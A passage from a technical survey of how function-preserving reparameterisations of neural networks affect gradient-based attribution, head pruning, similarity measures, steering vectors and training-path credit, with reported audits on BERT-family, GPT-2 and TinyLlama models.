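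Any reason to prefer one rule must therefore come from outside the function. The weight might have a physical unit, or training might have kept the two norms nearly equal. Often the reason is only a convention, like the one in models of protein sequences that makes interchangeable parameters sum to zero. In that case, two research groups can compare their credits only if both have adopted the convention.

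## Controlled experiments: same predictions, different parameter scores

The theorems establish that misleading gauges exist, but not how much rescaling a real model changes an ordinary score. Kim measured this in a series of audits. Each audit takes a trained model, rescales it without changing its function, and runs both versions on the same examples. If any prediction changes by more than rounding can explain, the run does not count. Otherwise the audit computes a gradient score in both versions, compares the rankings, and then carries out the decision the ranking is meant to guide, such as which attention heads to delete. Because the outputs match, a difference in the decisions can only come from the parameterisation.

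### Attention heads in text classifiers

The main set has 66 audits of four fairly small language models: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Other people had already trained them to classify English text, for example to judge whether a film review is positive (the SST-2 task) or whether two sentences paraphrase each other (MRPC). Each audit rescales either the query–key pairs or the value–output pairs in one layer. A layer has 12 heads, and each head gets its own factor, from 0.125 to 10, which multiplies one matrix of the pair and divides the other. No prediction changed in any audit, and no logit changed by more than about 0.000015.

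Kim ranked the heads by the size of their gradients on 128 examples. In the median audit, the top three heads of the two versions had only one head in common, which is also the median for two sets of three heads drawn at random from 12. In a larger set of runs, with factors in the same range, an average of between 36 and 51 per cent of the top three stayed the same, depending on the model and task, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. Rescaling by these factors therefore destroys much of the ranking but not all of it.

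Kim also used the construction behind the any-ranking theorem to choose the factors for one DistilBERT model. Factors between 0.16 and 4.5 were enough to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads in a layer without changing any predictions.

Gradient size also matters in private training, which clips each example's gradient to limit how much a model can learn from it. The audits set the clipping threshold at the median gradient norm of the original version, so half the examples were above it. In the median audit, 20.8 per cent of the examples crossed the threshold after the rescaling. In some audits 50 per cent did, as happens when every norm ends up above the old median. But the order of the examples by gradient norm hardly changed. In a separate set of DistilBERT runs, the rank correlation between the two versions averaged 0.998 even with the widest range of factors. Most of the changed clipping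 decisions therefore come from keeping the threshold fixed while the norms grow, and resetting it to the new median would probably leave few of them.

Removing heads shows whether the changed rankings matter. Removing the same head has the same effect in both versions, so any difference in accuracy comes from which heads are removed. When Kim removed the three lowest-ranked heads of a single layer, the two versions' accuracies differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. When Kim removed the three highest-ranked heads, the difference reached 10.1 points. In another 14 audits, Kim rescaled every layer, ranked all the heads of a model together, and removed 15 per cent of them. The difference reached 27.2 points when the highest-ranked heads were removed and 43.9 points when the lowest-ranked were.

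### The ELECTRA case

The difference of 43.9 points comes from an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews with 95.18 per cent accuracy. The rule removes the 22 of its 144 attention heads with the smallest gradients. After pruning, accuracy was 50.92 per cent for the published model and 94.84 per cent for a copy with rescaled query and key matrices. Before pruning, the two models made the same prediction on all 128 test sentences checked, and their logits differed by at most 0.0000125.

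The two lists of 22 heads had 18 in common. The list from the published version included all 12 heads of the final layer, while the list from the rescaled version left out heads 1 and 8 of that layer. The other two heads that were only on the published version's list are in earlier layers, as are all four that were only on the rescaled version's list.

A layer without attention heads can't move information between words, which may be why removing all the heads in the final layer did so much damage. The damaged classifier labelled 444 of the 872 validation sentences correctly, the same score as a DistilBERT classifier in Kim's study before any fine-tuning. This suggests that both gave nearly every sentence the same label. Kim did not test whether heads 1 and 8 do something special or whether any two heads in the final layer would have been enough.

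The overlap between two lists is a poor guide to how much the choice between them matters. The Jaccard index of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number that belong to either. For ELECTRA it is 18/26, or 0.69, the highest value in the 14 audits that removed low-ranked heads, yet this pair had the largest difference in accuracy. The published version produced the harmful list, so the rescaling did not spoil a ranking that had worked.

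### Images, text generation and adapters

The opposite happened with a vision transformer, an attention model for images, that sorts small photographs into ten classes with 98.51 per cent accuracy. Kim removed the 22 highest-ranked of its 144 heads. With the published version's ranking, accuracy fell to 15.75 per cent, so the ranking had identified heads that were important to its accuracy. With the ranking from a copy with rescaled value and output matrices, accuracy fell only to 89.62 per cent. A gauge-dependent score can therefore be useful in the gauge that training produced, although the function itself does not guarantee this. As a control, Kim also computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is an observable. It differed between versions by less than 1 per cent.

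For models that generate text, damage is measured by perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. In one layer of GPT-2-medium, the scores from the two versions gave entirely different sets of three heads to prune. Pruning one set raised perplexity from 46.75 to 46.92, while pruning the other raised it to 50.09 and gave worse results on 120 of the 128 blocks of test text. Across all layers of GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, the two versions had a median of one head in common among their top three. In one audit of GPT-2-large, rounding changed one of about 2,000 next-token predictions. No other prediction changed in any of these tests.

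TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, is the largest model in the study. Its 32 query heads per layer share four key and value heads, so the heads in each group must be rescaled by the same factor. Three heads were chosen for pruning in each of the two versions, and the median overlap was zero. Kim also rescaled the up and down weights of the model's SwiGLU channels in three layers. A median of 35 per cent of the 128 highest-ranked channels in a layer stayed in the top 128. This is low given that the model's function did not change, but higher than the 2 per cent or so expected from choosing at random among 5,632 channels.

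Rescaling had little effect on the accuracy of pruned LoRA adapters. Kim trained three adapters for DistilBERT and three for RoBERTa, rescaled their coordinates, and deleted the quarter of coordinates with the smallest gradients from both the original and rescaled versions. For DistilBERT, about 55 of the 96 deleted coordinates were the same in both versions, and the median difference in accuracy was 0.34 points. For RoBERTa, about 45 of 72 were the same, and the median difference was zero. An adapter can evidently lose many different sets of coordinates with little change in accuracy, so good accuracy after pruning does not confirm that the deleted coordinates were the unimportant ones.

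### Milder rescalings

Kim describes the extreme factors of 0.125 and 10 as a stress test. The next table shows how the results for DistilBERT change with the range of factors. The first two columns of results are averages over 324 audits covering every layer, several sizes of test set and three random shuffles. The last column comes from 216 separate audits.

| Range of factors | Share of top three heads kept | Rank correlation of heads | Clipping decisions changed |
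|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 79% | 0.84 | 3.4% |
| 0.25 to 4 | 61% | 0.66 | 10.0% |
| 0.125 to 10 | 51% | 0.55 | 19.0% |

RoBERTa was more sensitive. With factors between 0.5 and 2, only 56 to 63 per cent of its top three heads stayed in the top three on average, depending on the task.

These mild factors can still change a pruned model's accuracy considerably. When Kim removed the lowest-ranked 15 per cent of heads from RoBERTa on the paraphrase task, the two versions differed by 17.9 points. On a task about whether a passage answers a question, removing the highest-ranked 15 per cent gave a difference of 18.5 points, but removing the lowest-ranked gave only 0.4. On film reviews, no difference reached one point, even with the extreme factors. Larger factors do not always do more harm, because the damage depends on which heads are removed. Removing the highest-ranked heads from GPT-2-large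 made the two versions' perplexities differ by 18.3 with the mild factors and by 7.5 with the extreme ones.

### How the repaired scores did

On the same 66 audits, Kim tested three of the scores that rescaling should not affect: weight norm times gradient norm (which Kim calls path-normalised), the gradient norm after balancing, and ablation of a whole head. All three gave the same top three heads in both versions in every audit. Balancing also produced identical lists in all 14 audits that ranked a whole model's heads together, so the difference in accuracy was zero.

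The algebra already guarantees these results apart from rounding, so the audits confirm only that the code works and that rounding does no harm. Agreement between two copies doesn't show that a score finds the right heads. Normalising by the diagonal empirical Fisher is a less certain repair because it uses damping. Kim tried it on one RoBERTa layer, where the raw rankings of the two versions were negatively correlated. After the repair, the rankings had a correlation of 0.965 and the same top three. Kim does not report an audit of the score on the product matrix, which is the only gradient-based repair that also survives mixing.

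One experiment supports Kim's caution that an invariant score can still rank heads badly. RoBERTa classified paraphrases with 91.18 per cent accuracy. Kim removed its seven lowest-ranked heads, ranked the rest again, and repeated this until 28 of the 144 were gone. Ranking by raw gradients left accuracy at 89.22 per cent in the original version and 89.95 per cent in the rescaled one. Ranking by balanced gradients left it at 88.24 per cent in both, worse by only four to seven sentence pairs out of 408. For ELECTRA, balancing made the two lists identical, but it changes the published model very little because that model's query and key norms were already almost equal. The shared list may well be close to the harmful one.

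### What ablation holds fixed

Ablation removes one component, keeps the input and all the other parameters fixed, and lets the later layers respond. It therefore measures how the whole model behaves after an intervention. Rescaling or mixing inside a head cannot change the result, although it does depend on other factors.

Kim replaces an ablated head's output with zero and tests no other value. The credit that zero-ablation gives to a head depends on the gauge in any model that has both value and output biases, as BERT and GPT-2 do. As described earlier, a constant added to a head's value bias passes unchanged through the attention average, and the layer's output bias can cancel it. Suppose a head adds 1 to some coordinate of the residual stream on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half. We can lower its value bias so that it adds −1 or 1 instead, and raise the output bias by 2 to keep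 the layer's output the same. Replacing the head's output with zero originally changed the coordinate by 1 or 3, a root-mean-square change of 2.24, but now changes it by only 1. Kim's rescalings leave the output bias alone, so the audits could not have detected this dependence.

Replacing the output with its average solves the problem. The average is 2 in the first version and 0 in the second, but the root-mean-square change is 1 in both. The average depends on the choice of reference inputs. If they all come from the first half, the replacement is the value the head gives on those inputs, and the change becomes 1.41 in both versions. The reference inputs determine what the head's importance is measured against, and no invariance argument can settle which ones to use.

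A head's score also depends on how we measure the effect of removing it. Kim measures how much the logits change, so a head that raised every logit by the same amount would get a high score even though removing it would leave every probability unchanged. Ablating heads one at a time also reveals little about the effect of removing several together. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both does serious damage.

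Ablation also requires a component that means the same thing in every version of the model, which is true of a head but not of a coordinate of a low-rank product. Kim wrote the final weight matrices of seven classifiers as low-rank products and mixed the products' coordinates. This left the classifiers' predictions unchanged, but the average effect of deleting a coordinate became 0.91 to 1.53 times its original value.

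### Limits of the audits

Even the mild factors, which go up to 2, are larger than those needed to balance the published models' paired matrices, which lie between 0.84 and 1.08. Kim argues that variation of the size found in ordinary models is enough to change a conclusion, but the audits did not test factors that small. The smooth trend in the DistilBERT results suggests that such small factors would have a modest effect.

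The conclusions are also limited because the audits that fail use the raw gradient norm of the weights. Kim points out that the head-pruning method of Michel and colleagues (2019) instead uses the derivative with respect to a switch on each head's output, and that rescaling does not change scores that multiply a weight or an activation by its gradient. The results therefore do not overturn findings based on those scores. They apply directly to private training, which uses raw gradient norms, and to any comparison of gradient sizes between heads.

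All of this evidence comes from a single author, and the largest model has 1.1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Size should not affect the algebra, because larger transformers allow the same rescalings, but it could affect how much accuracy depends on a few heads. More importantly, none of the audits starts from an explanation that researchers had already accepted. For example, nobody had claimed that the 22 lowest-ranked heads of ELECTRA were irrelevant to film reviews. A direct test would take a published claim that certain weights or heads produce some behaviour, rewrite the model, and repeat the original analysis on it.

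### Distances between hidden states

Researchers also interpret the hidden state, the vector of activations at some layer, and often treat two inputs as similar if their hidden states point in similar directions. They usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested whether cosine similarity depends on the gauge. The experiment multiplied the last hidden state h by an invertible matrix D and replaced the classifier's weights W with WD⁻¹, so the logits stayed the same.

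In a small network that reads handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The two lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.72. Two lists of ten with that index share about 8.4 members, so about 16 per cent of the neighbours changed, not 28 per cent as in Cain's reading. A small image network with 68 per cent accuracy gave nearly the same index, although its cosine similarities changed by only 0.05.

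The size of the effect depends on how unevenly D stretches space. In the image network, Cain varied the ratio of D's largest stretch to its smallest. At a ratio of 1, D is a rotation and the cosines stay the same. At a ratio of 20, cosines changed by 0.08 on average, and 37 per cent of the inputs had a different nearest neighbour.

These matrices were inserted by hand into one layer of small models, and they allow a wider range of changes than the rewritings described earlier. If the hidden layer ends in a ReLU, its weights generally cannot absorb D, so the original architecture could not store the altered network. The experiment therefore does not show that training could have produced the altered cosines.

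Cain proposes whitening as a canonical form. Whitening rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, and the cosines then no longer depend on D. But in the digit network, the variance along different directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. If the weak directions are mostly noise, the similarities will reflect that noise. Cain did not test whether the whitened similarities are more useful than the original ones.

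### Networks with the same task and different similarity matrices

Rotating the hidden states leaves their dot products unchanged, so neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often compare networks using a representational similarity matrix, which lists the dot products between the responses to each pair of stimuli. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that even this matrix can differ between networks that perform the same task equally well.

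Their smallest example has four ReLU neurons that respond to directions on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ. The four stimuli are also 90 degrees apart. If φ is 0, each stimulus excites exactly one neuron, and the dot product between the responses to neighbouring stimuli is 0. If φ is 45 degrees, each stimulus excites two neurons equally, and the dot product is ½. An analyst would describe the first network as having a separate neuron for each stimulus and the second as having a mixed code.

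A linear readout can recover the stimulus perfectly at every φ because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. The four neurons form two opposite pairs, and each pair transmits one coordinate of the stimulus without loss, whichever way the axes point. Rotating the neurons and the readout together therefore leaves the function exactly unchanged. In general, rescaling or reordering the units cannot produce this rotation.

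Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth tested whether training leaves φ undetermined by training 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. They estimated each network's φ from the angles to which its hidden units responded. Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity between the responses to two images 25 degrees apart correlated strongly with the size of φ (0.76), but the reconstruction error did not (0.03). Centred kernel alignment, a standard score for comparing two networks, fell as the difference between their angles grew (correlation −0.91). Someone who used this score would conclude that some of the networks had learned different representations, when they differed mainly in an arbitrary starting angle.

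The effect weakens as more neurons cover the circle. When each neuron responds to half the circle and the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the similarity varies with φ over a range of

(2/n)·tan(π/n)

which is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But training does not always use the neurons it has. In some runs with 15 units, noisy training steps pushed the units into four groups that acted like four neurons. In others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four. The similarity matrix then varied as much as in the smallest example.

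The argument holds only for tasks in which rotation makes no difference. If upright images matter more than tilted ones, φ affects performance and is no longer arbitrary. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also analysed three standard image models and found that the similarity matrices varied with the starting angle, but they use this only to show that the dependence can occur, since those models may not treat all rotations alike. They do not consider the dependence a fault in every case, because a researcher may want to know whether a code is separate or mixed.

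### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's hidden state to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so making answers more formal is not enough to show that a vector represents formality. For small changes, a vector v moves the logits by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state. If J maps some direction to zero, adding that direction to v leaves the output unchanged. The model's weights stay fixed, so the ambiguity is in the intervention, not the parameterisation.

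The researchers tested this on two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they took 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and used the average difference between the hidden states at a middle layer as v. They then added a random vector perpendicular to v, generated answers to 100 new prompts, and used other models to score the answers for the trait. The scores with and without the addition differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and differences below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

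Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted a second vector for each trait, the direction in which the hidden states vary most. Its cosine similarity with the first vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores produced by the two vectors never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors point in partly opposite directions, but the scores differ by only 0.19. Very different vectors may have the same effect, or neither vector may have much effect on the scores. The reported effect sizes all compare one steering vector with another, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

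The logits support the claim of equivalence less well than the trait scores do. When the perpendicular vector was as long as v, adding it moved Llama's logits by 54 to 84 per cent as much as steering itself had, and Qwen's by 85 to 105 per cent, so the outputs were far from identical even if the trait scores were similar. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further still. The shift from adding the perpendicular vector, divided by the shift from this replacement, was about 0.7 for Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.68 for Llama. But geometry alone would produce similar ratios. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so replacing v with it moves the hidden state about √2 times as far as adding a perpendicular vector of the same length does. If the logits responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be about 1/√2,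 or 0.71. The ratio is lower if v moves the logits more than a random vector does, as it did in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many directions the output ignores is also indirect. They counted the directions in which hidden states vary across 200 prompts and found between 57 and 139, in spaces with thousands of dimensions. But 200 prompts can never reveal more than 200 such directions, and a direction in which the hidden states rarely vary may still strongly affect the output when someone pushes the state along it. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation in the hidden states and effect on the output. In a further test with different kinds of prompts, adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations in some conditions, which they attribute to noisy scoring. Their paper's title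 claims more than the evidence supports. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a similar score on a trait classifier does not show that two steering vectors are the same, or that either one is the model's own representation of the trait.

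## Observation: which parameterisation training and deployment produce

One can accept every theorem so far and still defend reading weights as they stand, because nobody draws a model at random from its orbit. Training starts from a known kind of random setting and follows a definite rule, so it reaches some of the settings that compute 6x and never reaches others. If the rule keeps paired matrices roughly in proportion, extreme gauges don't arise in practice, and the stored weights may carry information about what training did. Kim's vision transformer supports this view, since its gradient ranking picked out important heads in the published gauge but largely failed to in a rescaled copy.

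### What gradient descent conserves

Suppose training pushes the small model y = g·w·x towards a target output at x = 1, and let e be the rate at which the loss falls as the output rises. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the parameters at the rates

dg/dt = e·w and dw/dt = e·g

It follows that

d(g² − w²)/dt = 2g·(e·w) − 2w·(e·g) = 0

The difference g² − w² therefore keeps its starting value throughout the run, whatever the target or the loss. This is because the loss is constant along each orbit, so its gradient is perpendicular to the orbit, and a path that follows the gradient has no component along it. For networks with one hidden layer, Dong and Cheng likewise split the motion into a part along the orbit and a part that leaves it, and prove that only the second part changes the predictions to first order.

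At (1, 2) the difference of squares is −3. The only pair of positive numbers with that difference and a product of 6 is about (2.16, 2.77). Gradient flow from (1, 2) can't end at (2, 3), where the difference is −5, or at (6, 1), where it is 35. The starting point therefore determines the gauge of the final model.

The path also gives each parameter a definite credit. Adding up w·dg along it gives the gain

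½[Δy + (w² − g²)·ln(S₁/S₀)]

where Δy is the change in output and S₀ and S₁ are the sums g + w at the start and end. Here this is ½[4 + 3·ln(4.94/3)], or about 2.75, which leaves 1.25 for the weight.

A run that starts from (2, 1), which computes the same function 2x, ends near (2.77, 2.16), and the credits swap to 1.25 for the gain and 2.75 for the weight. The output rises at the rate e·(g² + w²), and g² + w² is the same in both runs whenever their outputs are equal, so the two models compute the same function at every moment of training. Recording the outputs after every step would therefore not show which parameter had received the larger share of the credit. Gradient flow only carries forward an imbalance that was there at the start, though the defender is right that training does not pick a gauge at random.

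The same derivation works for a product of matrices M = BA, where gradient flow conserves the matrix BᵀB − AAᵀ. Low-rank adapters usually start with B at zero and A random. The gradient for A is then zero at first, so under this convention B gets all the credit for the first step on any task.

### Step size, weight decay and Adam

Real training takes finite steps, adds penalties and seldom uses plain gradient descent. One gradient descent step of size η multiplies the imbalance g² − w² by 1 − η²e², so the imbalance slowly shrinks. With η = 0.01 and e = 1, it halves in about 6,900 steps. Once the output settles at its target, e is near zero and the imbalance stops shrinking, unless noise in the training examples keeps pushing the output back and forth.

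Weight decay works faster. At a fixed product, g² + w² is smallest when the two numbers are equal in size, and adding decay at rate μ to both parameters gives

d(g² − w²)/dt = −2μ(g² − w²)

so the imbalance shrinks exponentially. The blog post *When Equivalent Weights Train Differently* adds a qualification. Decay alone shrinks both factors in the same proportion and leaves their ratio where it was. The ratio improves only because the gradient keeps restoring the product that decay takes away.

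If decay applies to the weight but not to the gain, g² − w² rises at the rate 2μw² instead, and the gain keeps growing, though more and more slowly. This agrees with the explanation that Liu, Costello and Costello suggested for the very large gains in Gemma 3, but doesn't confirm it, because the calculation doesn't predict how large the gains should get.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. When gradients are steady, every parameter therefore moves by about the same amount per step. In an idealised version, the gain g and weight w rise by equal amounts, so w − g stays fixed and a run from (1, 2) to output 6 ends at (2, 3), which is checkpoint B of the earlier example.

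A third kind of rule is designed not to depend on the gauge. *When Equivalent Weights Train Differently* describes one that divides the step for each factor by the square of the other factor. In the small model, the gain g then moves at the rate e/w and the weight w at the rate e/g, so a step changes the output by the same amount at every setting on the orbit, and the ratio g/w stays constant.

| Idealised rule, starting from (1, 2) | What stays fixed | End point | Credit to g | Credit to w |
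|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | g² − w² | (2.16, 2.77) | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Equal steps, as in Adam | g − w | (2, 3) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gauge-corrected steps | g/w | (1.73, 3.46) | 2 | 2 |

Starting from (2, 1) swaps the credits in the first two rows and leaves the third unchanged. The third rule gives the same credits from every starting gauge, but only because it always splits the change in half.

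Plain gradient descent is also unstable in extreme gauges. For a model that should output 1, the blog post shows that a step of size η near the target lowers the loss only if η(g² + w²) is below about 2. In its example, two equivalent settings start with a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one balanced and the other rescaled by a factor of a million. After one step with η = 0.001, the balanced model has barely moved, while the rescaled model's loss has jumped to about 5 × 10¹¹. A run that began in such a gauge would fail and go unpublished, so published models probably lean towards balance for this reason too.

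### Loss Change Allocation

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, turned path-based credit into a measuring tool for neural networks. Loss Change Allocation records every training step and gives parameter i the credit

Σₜ (∂L/∂θᵢ at step t) × (change in θᵢ at step t)

where L is the loss on the entire training set, even though each step uses only a small batch. A negative total means that the parameter helped to lower the loss. Because single slopes are inaccurate on a curved loss, Lan and colleagues averaged the gradients at the beginning, middle and end of each step with weights 1, 4 and 1, and subdivided the steps until the accumulated error was below 1 per cent of the total.

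A parameter's share of the credit can differ between the loss and the output. Under gradient flow from (1, 2), with the loss ½(y − 6)², the loss falls by 8. The gain gets about 5.72 of that, or 71 per cent, compared with 69 per cent of the rise in output, because the loss falls fastest at the beginning, when the gain's share of the rise in output is largest.

Lan and colleagues applied the method to small image classifiers. On average, between 50 and 58 per cent of the parameters that had any effect were helping at a given step, and most individual weights alternated between helping and hurting. In a 20-layer residual network, the weights changed direction once every 6.7 steps on average. Because the helpful and harmful contributions mostly cancel, the remaining credits are small differences between large totals.

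The same network's first and last layers raised the loss overall in ten runs, which suggests freezing them. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values improved training, but freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less. A parameter's credit is thus a poor predictor of what would happen if it were frozen. In the small model, if the gain is frozen at 1, the weight rises to 6 and the model reaches the same function, even though the gain had received 2.75 of the 4 in credit when it was trained.

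Lan and colleagues prefer their credits to the Fisher information, which changes when one rescales ReLU layers. By the chain rule, rescaling a whole recorded run by the same factor leaves their credits unchanged. But rescaling the network before training produces a different run with different credits, as happened with the runs that started from (1, 2) and (2, 1). The method accurately describes one run but doesn't fully explain how the network learned the function.

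The method also requires access to the training run, so two published checkpoints aren't enough. Lan and colleagues had to compute gradients over the whole training set at every step, which made the method much slower than training itself.

Other papers use similar sums for more specific questions. *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019), published a few months earlier, adds up each parameter's contribution to the loss on an old task while the network learns a new one, and finds the sum most useful right after the switch to the new task. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) applies Loss Change Allocation to translation models and totals the credits over chosen intervals of training. *ExPLAIND* (2025) cites the method in a framework that combines attribution to a model's components, training data and training steps.

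*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) works from two checkpoints instead of the path. It learns a score for each parameter by generating answers with mixtures of the two models and using reinforcement learning to raise the scores of parameters whose replacement earns a reward. It then adds only the top-scoring part of the weight difference to the starting model. One test, on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, was to find the parameter changes that removed refusals.

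Such a graft is a hybrid model, so its success depends on the two checkpoints having matching gauges. Ordinary fine-tuning meets this condition because one checkpoint was trained from the other. The number of changed parameters also depends on the gauge. Training from (2, 3) to (4, 3) changes one parameter, but if someone later rewrites the result as the equivalent (6, 2), both parameters differ from their starting values. The finding that a small set of weights is responsible can therefore be true of a fine-tuning run without being a property of the change in behaviour.

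### How balanced published models are

Kim measured the imbalance in eight public checkpoints (seven text classifiers and a vision transformer). For each attention head, Kim divided the larger norm in each pair of matrices by the smaller and computed the factor that would make the two norms equal.

| | Query–key pairs | Value–output pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio, averaged over checkpoints | 1.023 | 1.093 |
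| 90th percentile, averaged over checkpoints | 1.063 | 1.170 |
| Largest ratio | 1.187 | 1.429 |
| Range of balancing factors | 0.918 to 1.055 | 0.837 to 1.077 |

These numbers support the defender's position. Most heads are within a few per cent of balance, while Kim's audits rescaled by factors of up to 10. Kim also fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews for three epochs. Accuracy rose from 51 to 90 per cent, and the median and largest ratios stayed the same to three decimal places.

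Kim attributes the balance to the conservation law, citing Du, Hu and Lee (2018), who proved it for networks such as those with ReLU units. Under this law, matrices whose norms start small and nearly equal should stay nearly equal in norm. The law explains the general pattern but probably not the remaining imbalance. If the two matrices of a pair each start as 49,152 random draws from the same distribution, their norms will typically differ by less than one per cent. Gradient flow would preserve this small difference between their squares, so a median ratio of 1.09 for value–output pairs suggests that something else moved them apart, unless the norms shrank a great deal. Adam is a plausible cause, because equal steps do not conserve g² − w². The unchanged ratios in DistilBERT are also weak evidence for conservation, since fine-tuning with a small learning rate may have moved the matrices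 very little.

A ratio of norms also describes only one of the 4,096 free dimensions of a query–key pair of width 64. Two matrices can have equal norms and still distribute their size very differently among the head's coordinates. The measurements therefore support cautious comparisons of the gradient norms of whole heads within one of these checkpoints, but give little support to claims about single coordinates inside a head. They also cover only attention matrices, and the gains in normalisation layers can be far from balanced.

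### Preferred axes

A single coordinate deserves a name only if something in the architecture or the training singles out its axis. In a feed-forward layer, the nonlinearity singles out the axes of the hidden units. François and Ravera (2026) point out in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* that across a whole transformer block, these nonlinearities, the biases and LayerNorm all restrict the choice of basis. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so it singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, but not any individual coordinate.

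Nothing of this kind acts on the value coordinates inside an attention head, and plain gradient descent adds no preference for particular axes. If we rotate a head's starting matrices, every later step rotates with them, so the random start determines the orientation of the final coordinates. With Adam, however, the direction in which the model moves depends on the axes in which the software stores it. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and both parameters take steps of equal size, so the step points along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the first axis lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and the step follows that axis, which is the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. Over many steps, this can make the stored axes special even where the function doesn't depend on them.

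Compression methods provide indirect evidence from trained transformers. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) lists three methods, QuaRot, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, that rotate a trained model to flatten the distribution of its weights before storing them with fewer bits. If training left no preferred axes, rotation would barely change that distribution. Rotation helps, which suggests that large values gather along the stored axes.

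We can't tell from this whether the optimiser or the architecture causes the special axes, or whether those axes mean anything. An axis may have unusually large values only because of how Adam scales its steps. Training the same network with Muon would be a fairer test of the optimiser's role. Muon replaces each matrix update with one of equal strength in all its directions. If the coordinates are rotated, Muon's steps rotate with them, so any preferred axes that remained would have to come from something other than the optimiser.

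### Training with less freedom

Several researchers treat the gauge as a nuisance for training and try to control it. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, adds a penalty for imbalance to the loss of a ReLU network. For each hidden unit the penalty is the square of

v = log(incoming norm) − log(outgoing norm)

Every rescaling orbit without zero norms contains a setting where all the penalties are zero. v can still change during ordinary training under the conservation law. As the small model goes from (g, w) = (1, 2) to (2.16, 2.77), log g − log w moves from −0.69 to −0.25, because a fixed difference between the squares has less effect on the ratio as both numbers grow. When the product shrinks, log g − log w moves away from zero.

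The penalty's gradient steps change the function, although Terin describes the penalty as acting only on redundant directions. At (6, 1), a step that lowers (log g − log w)² raises the weight six times as fast as it lowers the gain, so the product rises and the task loss has to bring it back down. The problem disappears only at balance. This may be one reason why strong penalties did harm in Terin's experiments, which fitted a one-dimensional curve with 20 hidden units. The average validation error was 0.517 without the penalty, 0.516 with a weak one and 0.63 with a strong one, and the first two figures differ by less than the spread between runs. At a learning rate of 0.02, training was unstable without the penalty and stable with a moderate one, though the stable runs had larger errors than unpenalised runs at lower learning rates.

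Shirodkar changes the optimiser but not the loss. Adam's equal steps are not perpendicular to the orbit, so part of each step moves along it. The modified optimiser separates the part of the gradient that lies along the orbit from the rest. It keeps Adam's individual scaling for the rest and allows only one common scale for each dimension of the orbit. A 12-layer language model trained well past fitting its data had a gap of 0.67 between validation and training loss, compared with 5.88 under AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay. A vision transformer reached a validation loss of 1.71 instead of 2.12. A third experiment used networks that begin to generalise only long after fitting their training data. At a depth of 24 layers, a version of the optimiser based on Muon succeeded from ten of eleven random starts, and plain Muon from none.

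Changing an optimiser in this way also changes the size and direction of its other steps, so the gauge may not account for all of the improvement. All the results also come from one author. They fit the arithmetic of the small model, where parameter settings that compute the same function take different steps. The gauge can help determine which function a run ends with, even though nobody can recover the gauge from that function.

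Removing the freedom from the architecture goes further. Kim says that Lim and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* by building networks with fewer parameter symmetries or none. Like a canonical form, this settles the division of credit in advance. If the designer of the small model fixes the gain at 1, the weight becomes an observable and gets all the credit for every change.

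François and Ravera object to breaking symmetries because it introduces preferred directions that may obscure structure in what a model has learned. They would rather train the paired products directly, but they report no experiments. One practical difficulty is the size of the products. For a residual stream of width 768 and a head of width 64, the query and key matrices together hold 98,304 numbers, while their product has 589,824 entries, so a practical method would still need a compact way to represent a low-rank matrix.

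### Rewriting a model for deployment

A checkpoint may not be in the gauge that training left it in. Engineers often quantise a model before deployment, rounding its weights and sometimes its activations to a small set of values. If a matrix's weights range from −10 to 10 and each is stored in 8 bits, the available values are about 0.08 apart. A channel whose weights all lie between −0.1 and 0.1 can then use only three values: −0.08, 0 and 0.08.

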